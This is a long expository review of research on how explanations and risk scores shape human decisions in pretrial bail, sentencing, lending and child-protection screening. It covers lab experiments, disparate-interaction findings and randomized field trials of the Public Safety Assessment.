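value of checking = chance the tool is wrong × chance that checking reveals the error × gain from correcting it

Suppose a tool is wrong 35% of the time and a participant earns 20 cents for correcting an error. If tracing a path through a maze reveals 90% of errors, checking is worth 6.3 cents on average, which may justify a few seconds of work. If reading a feature attribution reveals only 5% of the errors in re-arrest predictions, checking is worth about a third of a cent, and ignoring the explanation would be sensible.

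The effort account therefore works best where an explanation makes the answer easy to check, as in a maze. It is harder to apply to risk scores. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that paying people for accurate re-arrest predictions had no detectable effect, although their groups were small. Judges have far more at stake than 20 cents, but that doesn't make errors in a risk score easier for them to see.

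### Explanations that persuade whatever their quality

Lai and Tan isolated the persuasive effect of an explanation by making it meaningless, in a 2019 experiment that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyses. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the model's answer, while others also saw either a heat map of the words that mattered to the model or a randomly coloured one. In Lai and Tan's ranking, people accepted the model's answers more often with the random heat map than with no heat map, and more often still with the real one. Part of a heat map's effect therefore seems to come from its presence, regardless of which words it highlights.

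People's accuracy followed the same order. Liu and colleagues put accuracy on this task at about 51% for unaided people and 87% for the model. With a gap that large, almost anything that makes people follow the model more, even a random explanation, will improve their accuracy. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where people and the model were closer in accuracy, explanations raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

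How an explanation is presented may also matter. Spillner and colleagues report that the odds of people switching to the AI system's answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Coloured highlights had no significant effect. If 36% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises the share to 79%, or about twice as many people. The estimate for text is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22.

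Spillner and colleagues consider the three formats equal in content, but they tested them in two rounds that used different systems. In the first round, which included the no-explanation and highlights groups, the researchers fixed the suggestions in advance and then made explanations to match. The second round, which included the text and bar chart groups, used a real model and SHAP values. The change of system could account for some of the difference in switching.

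The evidence that explanations persuade people is weaker for re-arrest predictions. Alufaisan and colleagues found no evidence that explanations made people follow the model more often. Their participants learned the true outcome after every answer, which may have limited the effect of a convincing explanation. Lai and Tan's colours were also random rather than designed to mislead, so their experiment doesn't measure how far a deliberately misleading explanation could steer people.

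### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Explanations that mainly persuade should make people follow a tool too often. Explanations that leave people unable to check the tool's answers should make them follow it in the wrong cases, even if the overall rate is about right. These problems are hard to separate under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on how each case turns out. Suppose two defendants have Cole's exact record and score, and only one has a new arrest. If a judge follows the tool both times, one decision counts as appropriate reliance and the other doesn't, although the judge had identical information. Fok and Weld would instead base the definition on whether the tool could be expected to do better than the judge.

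*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* bases a measurement on this idea. In an invented example, a judge and a tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no predictions, so exactly one of them is right each time. In 50 routine cases, the tool is right 80% of the time. In the other 50, the court file contains important facts that the tool does not use, and it is right only 30% of the time.

Always following the tool would give 55 right answers, and never following it would give 45. The baseline is the better of these, 55. The benchmark is the best score available from the information at hand. A judge who followed the tool in all the routine cases and in none of the others would get 40 + 35 = 75. The possible improvement is therefore 20, and the framework divides the judge's shortfall into two parts:

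reliance loss = (benchmark − best score possible at the judge's own rate of following) / 20

discrimination loss = (best score possible at that rate − judge's actual score) / 20

Judges A and C choose at random which cases to follow the tool in. Judge B follows it in every routine case but also in 30 of the others.

| | Cases in which the judge follows the tool | Right answers, on average | Best score possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
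|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50 | 50 | 75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Judge B | 80 | 63 | 63 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Judge C | 60 | 51 | 71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Judge B could reach a score of 75 by following the tool less often. Judge A already follows it at the best rate, so general advice about trust would help little. Following the tool every time would raise A's score only to 55. A needs a way to recognise the cases that the tool handles badly.

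People in real experiments may resemble Judge A. In Bansal and colleagues' task with law school admission questions, participants followed the AI system somewhat too often, but *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* attributes little of their loss to that. Most of it was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either source. The main analysis sets a very high benchmark because it assumes a perfect reasoner could have known the outcomes in the data, so it counts some bad luck as poor discrimination. A more cautious version, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions.

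Under this framework, someone who reasoned perfectly from the record and the tool's output would gain nothing from an explanation computed from the same two things. An explanation can make that information easier for real people to use, but showing them how often the tool is right may help more. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who were told the model's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than people who saw the real heat map, and a similar reliance loss.

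### Making people answer first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a tool's answer, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply showing explanations. But people liked them less, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work. In a court, cognitive forcing might therefore help the most reflective judges more than the others.

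Answering first may also make people reject more good advice. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. When the AI was right and participants' first answers were wrong, they kept those answers about half the time. Everyone in the analysed data answered first, so the study can't show how many would have accepted the right answer if they had seen it immediately.

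Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment did make that comparison. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzes it and shows that answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. People followed the model at a rate closer to the ideal, but did not get better at choosing when to follow it. In the invented example, this would help Judge B more than Judge A.

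Fok and Weld suggest that cognitive forcing may work better with explanations that people can verify, since they could then spend the extra thought checking the explanation. For a risk score, that could mean asking the judge to confirm the most important recorded facts with both lawyers before choosing a release level.

A court could also have judges write down a provisional release level before they see the PSA's scores. This would take time, and some judges might become attached to their first choice. But it would give the court a record of unaided decisions, which it often lacks.

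## Do explanations change how evenly defendants are treated?

Two defendants with the same record get the same scores from the Public Safety Assessment, because none of its nine questions concerns race or income. But people, including judges, may respond to the same tool differently depending on the race or group of the person they are judging, which is called a disparate interaction. Experiments have found such differences when people see only a score, and explanations have not reliably removed them. In one lending experiment, explanations helped people notice that a model was biased against women, yet those who saw them accepted fewer women than those who did not.

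### The same score, a different response

Green and Chen (2019) introduced the term "disparate interactions" in *Disparate Interactions*, which reports an experiment run on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. They built a model from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. It used age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. Black and white defendants with the same score broke the terms of their release at statistically similar rates, so the model was fair by this common standard.

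Each of the 554 participants judged 25 defendants, estimating the chance that each would miss court or be arrested before trial. All participants saw each defendant's race and gender, and 304 also saw the model's estimate. Both groups judged defendants from the same set of 500, so Green and Chen could measure how much the model's estimate changed participants' average estimate for each defendant.

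| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was above the unaided average | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Influence when the score was below the unaided average | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |
| Answers above the model's estimate | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Answers equal to the model's estimate | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Answers below the model's estimate | 29.2% | 37.2% |

When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it had about 26% more influence for black defendants than for white ones (p = 0.02). The difference is small in percentage points. These scores averaged only 11 points above the unaided estimates, and they raised the estimates by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. This 1.2-point difference was not significant when Green and Chen compared defendants (p = 0.076), but it was when they treated every answer as a separate observation (p = 0.003).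 The first test is safer because answers about the same defendant are not independent.

Suppose Martin Cole is white, and another invented defendant, James Reed, is black and has exactly the same record. Without a score, people put both men's risk at 35%. The model then gives both 45%:

Cole: 35 + 0.54 × 10 = 40.4%

Reed: 35 + 0.68 × 10 = 41.8%

A judge who ordered monthly check-ins for estimates above 41% would order them only for Reed. If the model had given both men 25% instead, an influence of 0.6 would have lowered both estimates to 29%. Scores could therefore widen the gap between black and white defendants when they raise estimates, without narrowing it when they lower estimates. But few defendants are this close to a cutoff. If estimates ranged evenly from 20% to 70%, an extra 1.4 points would change the decision for about 3% of defendants.

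The example probably overstates the gap for two people with identical records, because the influence figures are averages over defendants whose records differed. Scores that raised estimates also had more influence when the defendant had more earlier convictions or faced a violent charge. The model had already counted convictions, so participants were in effect counting them twice. In the set of 500, 41% of black defendants and 27% of white defendants had an earlier conviction, so double counting would affect black defendants more even if participants ignored race.

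Differences in defendants' records also explain much of the pattern in the table's last three rows. After Green and Chen controlled for records and the model's estimates, race was not significantly related to how far people's answers were from the model's. Those rows are also weaker evidence about the score's effect. People who ignored the score would still give answers above or below it, and a score that reduced an existing racial gap could still leave this pattern.

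Seeing the score improved people's accuracy about equally for both groups, with 59% of the possible improvement for black defendants and 60% for white defendants. But error rates still differed by race. Among defendants who kept to the terms of release, people who saw the score gave a high risk estimate to 18% of black defendants and 9% of white defendants.

In Green and Chen's later experiment with six conditions, participants who saw a list of the score's features still responded differently depending on the defendant's race. This offers little support for the idea that such a list reduces double counting by showing that the score already includes the convictions. The list did not warn people against counting a feature again, and nobody seems to have tested such a warning.

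### When risk information changes what poverty means

The evidence from judges concerns social class. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to read about a man convicted of a drug offence and choose probation, jail or prison. Each judge read one of four versions, in which the defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either included or omitted risk assessment information. This information was the same for both men.

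Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* quotes the resulting probabilities of incarceration:

| | Relatively poor defendant | Relatively affluent defendant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | 13.7 points higher for the affluent defendant |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | 16.8 points higher for the poor defendant |

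The information raised the poor defendant's chance of incarceration by about 15 percentage points and lowered the affluent defendant's by about the same amount. The average stayed at about 53%, so a court that monitored only its overall incarceration rate would see no effect.

Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges weigh both blame for the past crime and the risk of a future one, and that poverty can make the past crime seem more understandable but a future one more likely. Risk information may have drawn judges' attention to the risk of a future crime. This is consistent with Green and Chen's 2021 finding that a score can change how much weight people give to risk as well as their estimate of it.

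The reversal needs replication, because the researchers had tentatively predicted that class would matter equally with and without the risk information. The total swing was 30.5 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 51, based on about 85 judges per version. The researchers also chose a case in which both probation and incarceration were reasonable, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom. It may be weaker still at a bail hearing, where the court is not supposed to decide how much punishment the defendant deserves.

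None of the judges saw an explanation of the risk information. A list of inputs might have reminded them which facts the tool had already counted, but it could also have drawn even more attention to risk.

### Noticing bias and following it anyway

Lawmakers and courts often restrict the use of characteristics such as race and gender, which researchers call protected features. A proxy feature carries information about a protected one. For example, a degree from a women's college reveals a good deal about gender. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice bias through a proxy as readily as bias through gender itself.

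Goyal and colleagues asked 350 online participants to predict whether people would repay small loans on time. The loans came from a real lending website, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and university. They assigned genders so that women repaid late more often, and then assigned universities according to gender. Some participants saw the applicant's gender and others saw the university. Within each group, some saw only the model's prediction and others also saw a bar chart of feature attributions.

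Goyal and colleagues treated a prediction of on-time repayment as acceptance and measured evenness with a ratio called demographic parity:

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

In each set of ten applicants, the model accepted two of the five women and three of the five men. Parity is the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, which here is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure, and under American anti-discrimination law a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

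After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model had failed this 0.8 test. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the significant changes:

| | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the feature attribution on noticing unfairness | More people noticed | None |
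| Effect of the feature attribution on parity | Fell | Fell |
| Effect of adding full disclosure to the attribution on noticing unfairness | None | More people noticed |
| Effect of adding full disclosure to the attribution on parity | None | Rose |

People were worse at noticing bias through the proxy, but the feature attribution made decisions less even in both cases. Participants' comments suggest that this happened because some accepted the model's weighting of universities when they saw the attribution, instead of relying on their own impressions. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after the disclosure, another wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

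Disclosure seems to have reversed some of the harm done by the attribution without adding any further benefit. People given both were better at noticing unfairness than people given neither, but the two groups' parity did not differ significantly. It is hard to credit the disclosure with all of the improvement, because every participant also answered a question about the model's fairness before the second set. The question alone is unlikely to have caused it, since people without the attribution answered it too and their parity did not improve.

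Feature attributions also made people's predictions more accurate, which could easily mislead an evaluator. The researchers had built a link between gender and late repayment into the data, so participants who followed the bias got more answers right. The same could happen in an experiment on re-arrest if police watch some groups more closely than others.

The PSA raises a harder problem than the invented universities. Those universities carried no information about repayment except through gender, so ignoring them was a reasonable correction. Missed court dates and convictions are more common among black defendants in Green and Chen's data, but they also help predict what a defendant will do. If the judge were told that convictions are correlated with race, he or she still wouldn't know how much to adjust Cole's score.

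Explanations that reveal bias can also lead people to change correct predictions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied feature-based explanations of a model that read biographies and predicted whether someone was a teacher or a professor. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model when the explanation highlighted gendered words, but their decisions were neither better nor fairer. For example, if the model correctly identifies a woman as a professor and highlights the word "she", a reader who objects to the use of gender might change the answer to "teacher", which is wrong and fits the stereotype they wanted to avoid.

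*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the 2026 parole experiment, makes the more hopeful claim that explanations based on a definition of fairness lead people to make fairer decisions. The researchers balanced the order of the displays to separate their effects from those of practice. An explanation written to expose unfairness may work better than one written to explain a prediction, but the experiment was small.

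### Explanations that look fair

Another line of research asks how fair a decision seems to the people reading the explanation. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles:

| Style | Corresponding term | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Feature attribution | How strongly each fact counted for or against the person |
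| Sensitivity | Counterfactual explanation | Which changes to the facts would have changed the decision |
| Case-based | Comparable case | A similar person from the past and what happened to them |
| Demographic | None | How often people of the same age, gender or occupation had each outcome |

All the decisions were fictional refusals or penalties, such as a rejected loan application or a more expensive car insurance policy. In one online experiment, 325 people saw either one explanation style throughout or no explanation, and style made little significant difference to how fair they considered the decisions. In another, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and the differences were clear. Case-based explanations seemed less fair, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations.

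Court officials who choose a display by comparing four sample screens side by side are like the 65 people, and may form strong views about which one is fair. The judges who later use the chosen screen every day will be more like the 325, for whom the style hardly mattered.

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used the same four styles with real predictions from COMPAS data. The researchers trained one model that included race and a second version on data altered to reduce racial bias, which nearly eliminated the weight on race and left accuracy at about 67%. In September 2018, 160 Mechanical Turk workers each saw six defendants and rated how fairly the software had made its predictions. The researchers chose two of the six because changing only the defendant's race could change the original model's prediction.

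Participants rated the altered model as fairer and predictions for the race-sensitive cases as less fair, so their ratings reflected real problems. Sensitivity explanations showed the use of race most directly. In one example, participants read that the software would have predicted no new offence for a defendant, Nolan, if he had been white. But such statements lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already considered using race unfair. A third of participants considered it fair or had no firm view.

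Comparable cases again received somewhat lower ratings, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06 and 0.08 against the two styles that describe the whole model). One participant sensibly objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, little more than half of whom had reoffended. Dodge and colleagues found that in 16% of their test cases, most people with an identical record had the opposite outcome to the model's prediction. In another 24%, the split was close to even. The comparable cases seemed less fair partly because they showed how uncertain the predictions were.

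A display can therefore look fairer because it reveals less. If a county replaced the sentence about Nolan's race with a demographic table, fairness ratings might rise even though the model and its predictions stayed the same. Neither Binns and colleagues nor Dodge and colleagues measured whether explanations made people's own decisions more even. Dodge's participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend, but before seeing the software's answer. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, which measured both perceptions and decisions, people who saw the gender bias more clearly also made less even decisions.

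### Which way does the racial effect run?

The experiments found different effects. In Green and Chen's 2018 study, participants went below the model's estimate less often for black defendants than for white ones. In their 2021 study, simulations implied that the score reduced detention more for white defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants lowered scores more for black defendants. In Kuhl and Bush's hiring task, counterfactual explanations reversed the bias that people adopted from the recommendations.

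Timing is one possible reason the two studies' results differ. The American protests of 2020 over race and policing came between Green and Chen's first experiment and the publication of Ibrahim and colleagues' study in 2023, and participants may have become more wary of harsh scores for black defendants. The platform is a less likely reason, because both teams recruited on Mechanical Turk, though its workers change over the years. Explanations could account for the difference only if Ibrahim and colleagues' participants behaved differently when they saw the score without an explanation.

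The size of the scores could also produce this pattern without any change in attitudes. If people distrust extreme scores and move every answer a fifth of the way toward 5 on a ten-point scale, a score of 8 falls to 7.4 and a score of 4 rises to 4.2. When black defendants have higher scores on average, as they did from COMPAS in Broward County, this adjustment lowers their scores more, even if people ignore race. Green and Chen's model gave no defendant more than a 60% risk, so their participants had fewer high scores to reduce.

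To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to show people the same records with only the race changed, and randomly assign them to see a score with or without an explanation. The main result would be how much the explanation changed the racial gap. Studying a gap as small as the one between Cole and Reed would require a very large experiment. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting an explanation that completely removed a gap of 1.4 points would take about 6,400 independent estimates for each combination of race and display. That is 25,600 in total, or over 1,000 people judging 25 defendants each. Skeem and colleagues detected a larger effect, a reversal, with 340 judges, but that sample would be too small to detect a difference of this size.

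## What happens in working courts and child protection agencies?

In laboratory experiments, people moved their judgments partway toward a tool's output but seldom became much better at telling when it was wrong. Judges in working courts seem to respond similarly, while a trial in child protection had a more encouraging result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed the research on criminal courts in 2026, conclude that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Nearly all of the field evidence compares decisions made with a tool to decisions made without one, so it can't show whether adding an explanation to the score would change decisions further.

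### One judge in Dane County

Researchers ran a randomized trial of the PSA in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go free without depositing money. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part and saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the trial's cases, and presents its results as an illustration of its method, not the trial's final analysis.

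The counts below come from the study's preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). "PSA" here means the recommendation that the county's matrix derives from the scores. The researchers could work out this recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge didn't see it.

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
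| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In Dane County, seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Disagreements also fell by about a fifth when Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed laypeople a yes-or-no prediction, though the match may be partly luck given the standard error in Dane County. Still, the judge took the tool into account and did not defer to it much more than laypeople do.

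The judge's overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the PSA increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 52% of the time after seeing the recommendation and 43% of the time without seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail 11% of the time after seeing the recommendation and 15% of the time without seeing it.

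### Did the judge make fewer mistakes?

To count a judge's mistakes, researchers need to know what each defendant would have done on a signature bond. They can observe this only for defendants who got one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment solves part of the problem because two large random groups should contain nearly the same share of people who would stay free of arrest on a signature bond, even though nobody knows that share. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, 58 get a signature bond and stay free of arrest when the judge doesn't have the PSA, and 60 do when the judge has it. With the PSA, the judge must then have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about two fewer people. Researchers can directly count the opposite mistake, a signature bond followed by a new arrest.

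Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly change either kind of mistake or the two combined, whether they looked at all defendants or separately at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. They also found no clear sign that the judge got better at choosing which recommendations to override. The judge followed the tool more often without deciding better, as many laypeople did in the laboratory.

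They then asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA's recommendations. Random assignment helps less with this question because no case was assigned to the tool alone. The defendant's later behaviour shows which was right when the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, but not when the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. Only 159 of the 1,891 cases were of this second kind, so the researchers could put fairly narrow upper and lower limits on the difference between the judge and the tool.

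The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail considerably more often than the judge did. Whether the evidence shows it was less accurate overall depends on the outcome measured and on how one weighs an unnecessary cash bail against a signature bond followed by that outcome. For missed court dates and violent arrests, the preprint reports that the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes in total. For new arrests of any kind, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as the other mistake. At lower ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and it does not favour the PSA at any ratio.

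The tool's recommendations were harsh because of Dane County's matrix as well as the scores. The matrix recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25%. The result is therefore evidence about local policy as much as about the PSA's predictions.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its choices, too, were harsher than the judge's. Current models are far more capable, but they would have had only the same few facts about each defendant.

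Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA. The rule they found would show it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, and it would have reduced mistakes by only about one percentage point.

### Utah, where the tool was more lenient than the judges

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges made their first decision online, from a file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The file contained the charges, a police officer's short sworn account of the arrest and whatever criminal history the judge looked up. For a random half of defendants, it also included the PSA. This setting is closer to a laboratory experiment than most courtrooms are, although the defendants and decisions were real.

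Utah judges released 18% of defendants on their own recognizance (without requiring money) when they did not have the PSA and 24% when they did. Where the PSA recommended such a release, judges granted it 28% of the time if they saw the recommendation and 20% of the time if they did not, so they refused most of the recommended releases even with the PSA.

The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. In both places, judges moved toward the recommendations but kept most of their own habits, as Albright found in Kentucky. The effect on how many people must pay for their release therefore depends largely on how harsh local officials make the recommendations compared with what judges already do.

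*Triage Score* also questions how researchers should define a mistake. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court releases someone without cash bail, but a judge also needs to know whether cash bail would change that. Suppose it would lower Martin Cole's chance of a new arrest from 45% to 40%, and another defendant's from 45% to 15%. Their risk scores are the same. If the harm of a new arrest counts as 1 and the harm of imposing cash bail counts as 0.1, cash bail is worthwhile for the other man because it prevents 0.30 of an arrest on average. The judge should release Cole without it because it would prevent only 0.05.

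Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types:

| Type | Arrested if released? | Arrested with cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

The Dane County analysis counted cash bail as correct for anyone who would have had a new arrest on a signature bond. This treats the preventable and hopeless types alike, although cash bail does not prevent an arrest in the hopeless cases. A triage score, which nobody has yet built for a court, would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each type. The 2026 paper develops the framework and uses it to re-examine the Utah decisions under different assumptions about costs.

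Under this framework, the more harm one thinks cash bail does, the wider the range of other assumptions under which Utah's judges did better with the PSA. This is unsurprising, because the PSA made them more lenient. Under other assumptions, the results were inconclusive or judges did better without it. Anyone who claims that a tool "improved decisions" therefore needs to state how they weighed unnecessary bail against new arrests.

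The method also requires a stronger assumption than the Dane County analysis, namely that the researchers know everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the defendant's later behaviour. This is more plausible in Utah than elsewhere, because the researchers had the same files as the judges and included the text of the police accounts in their analysis. But a judge who remembered a defendant from an earlier case would still have known something the researchers did not.

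### Most overrides make matters worse, but some judges do better

Judges often disagree with risk tools. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether they are right when they do, in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in the United States to use a pretrial risk tool. Judges there see a recommendation to release or detain, and often override it in both directions.

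The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a simple comparison of arrest rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. For a judge who releases 70% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or had a new arrest if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the recommendation but ranks defendants in the same order would match the algorithm on this test, so a judge can do better or worse only by disagreeing about who is risky.

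The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if they had been released. But cases in the city go to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers therefore estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from the pattern across judges with different release rates. They got similar results with several methods of extrapolation.

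On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have shown a court which judges were making good ones. A court could not have identified the better judges by age, politics or experience either, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

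The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, even though one person's arrest is almost no evidence of what the next defendant will do.

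Dane County's judge did better than the tool while most judges in this city did worse, but the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they compared how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants by risk. The Dane County comparison included the effect of a harsher matrix. If Ben-Michael and colleagues had compared the judge with a version of the PSA that recommended cash bail in 25% of cases, the tool might have done better. Dane County's single judge could also have resembled the 10% of judges in this city who did better than the algorithm.

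All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the tool, so the study cannot show whether it improved or worsened their decisions. The study also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, as the law there requires. A judge who instead released a single parent for the children's sake would look like a poor forecaster.

### A score without an explanation in child protection

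The most encouraging field result comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomized trial in a Colorado county that ran between November 2020 and March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five child protection workers met on weekday mornings, read each report of abuse or neglect aloud, looked up the family's history and agreed on whether to send an investigator. They investigated about 30% of reports.

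For a random set of households, the teams could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, based mostly on the household's past contact with child protection services. The screen displayed the highest score in the household most prominently. It also showed the estimated probability in one corner, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the 1–20 score. The screen did not explain why a score was high or low. The teams knew what kinds of facts the model used, and that these did not include the allegation they had just read.

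Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state, which do not depend on what the agency itself noticed:

| Hospital visits per child | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
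| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six measures fell, but none of the declines was significant at the 5% level. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six measures before the trial but not how they would combine them, and some other combinations gave weaker results. The number of children with extreme levels of harm fell by 60% (p = 0.004), but this analysis was also unplanned and depends on a difference of about 20 children. Foster care placements and new reports about the same children did not change significantly. The evidence that the tool protected children is promising, but another trial should confirm the size of the effect before anyone relies on it.

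With the score, the teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate children with high scores more often than before, so their reliance was close to zero by the measures used in most laboratory experiments.

Grimon and Mills looked for the reason in the teams' discussion notes. Teams that had the score seem to have paid more attention to things it did not cover, such as the make-up of the family and changes since earlier reports. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers had written that they were unsure. One plausible explanation is that the score gave teams a quick summary of the family's history, which freed them to think about what the new allegation meant in light of it. The notes can't prove this, because teams didn't write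 down everything they considered.

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations direct attention to the facts the formula uses, but these teams may have benefited from knowing what it left out. If so, a bail judge could treat the PSA as a summary of Cole's past record and spend the hearing on his housing, his health and the strength of the pending charge. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city appear to have done something like this.

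The trial also provides evidence on fairness. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were about the same. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Harm to children from disadvantaged groups also seemed to fall more than harm to others, but these differences were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the study reported a highly significant joint test, but the researchers withdrew that result after tracing it to an error in how they used their statistical software.

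### Judges who cite scores selectively or ignore them

Interviews can show how judges use scores from day to day, which is hard to see in the average effects that trials measure. Sino Esthappan interviewed American pretrial judges for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) and found that they used scores selectively. Judges could use a score to get through a crowded docket or defend a decision, and could set it aside when it helped with neither. A judge who cites a low score when releasing someone may have intended to release that person anyway, so a mention of the score in written reasons is poor evidence that it changed the decision. A high rate of agreement is also poor evidence, since Dane County's judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of the cases in which the judge never saw it.

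Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a tool the state's sentencing commission had introduced to predict reoffending. Some called it useless. After years of opposition, the commission had decided to show judges a suggestion to seek more information about certain defendants, typically through a pre-sentence report, instead of a risk score. The suggestion added nothing in a county where judges already ordered such reports routinely. Pruss argues that local habits, the commission's changes and poor communication explain why judges ignored the tool better than distrust of algorithms does.

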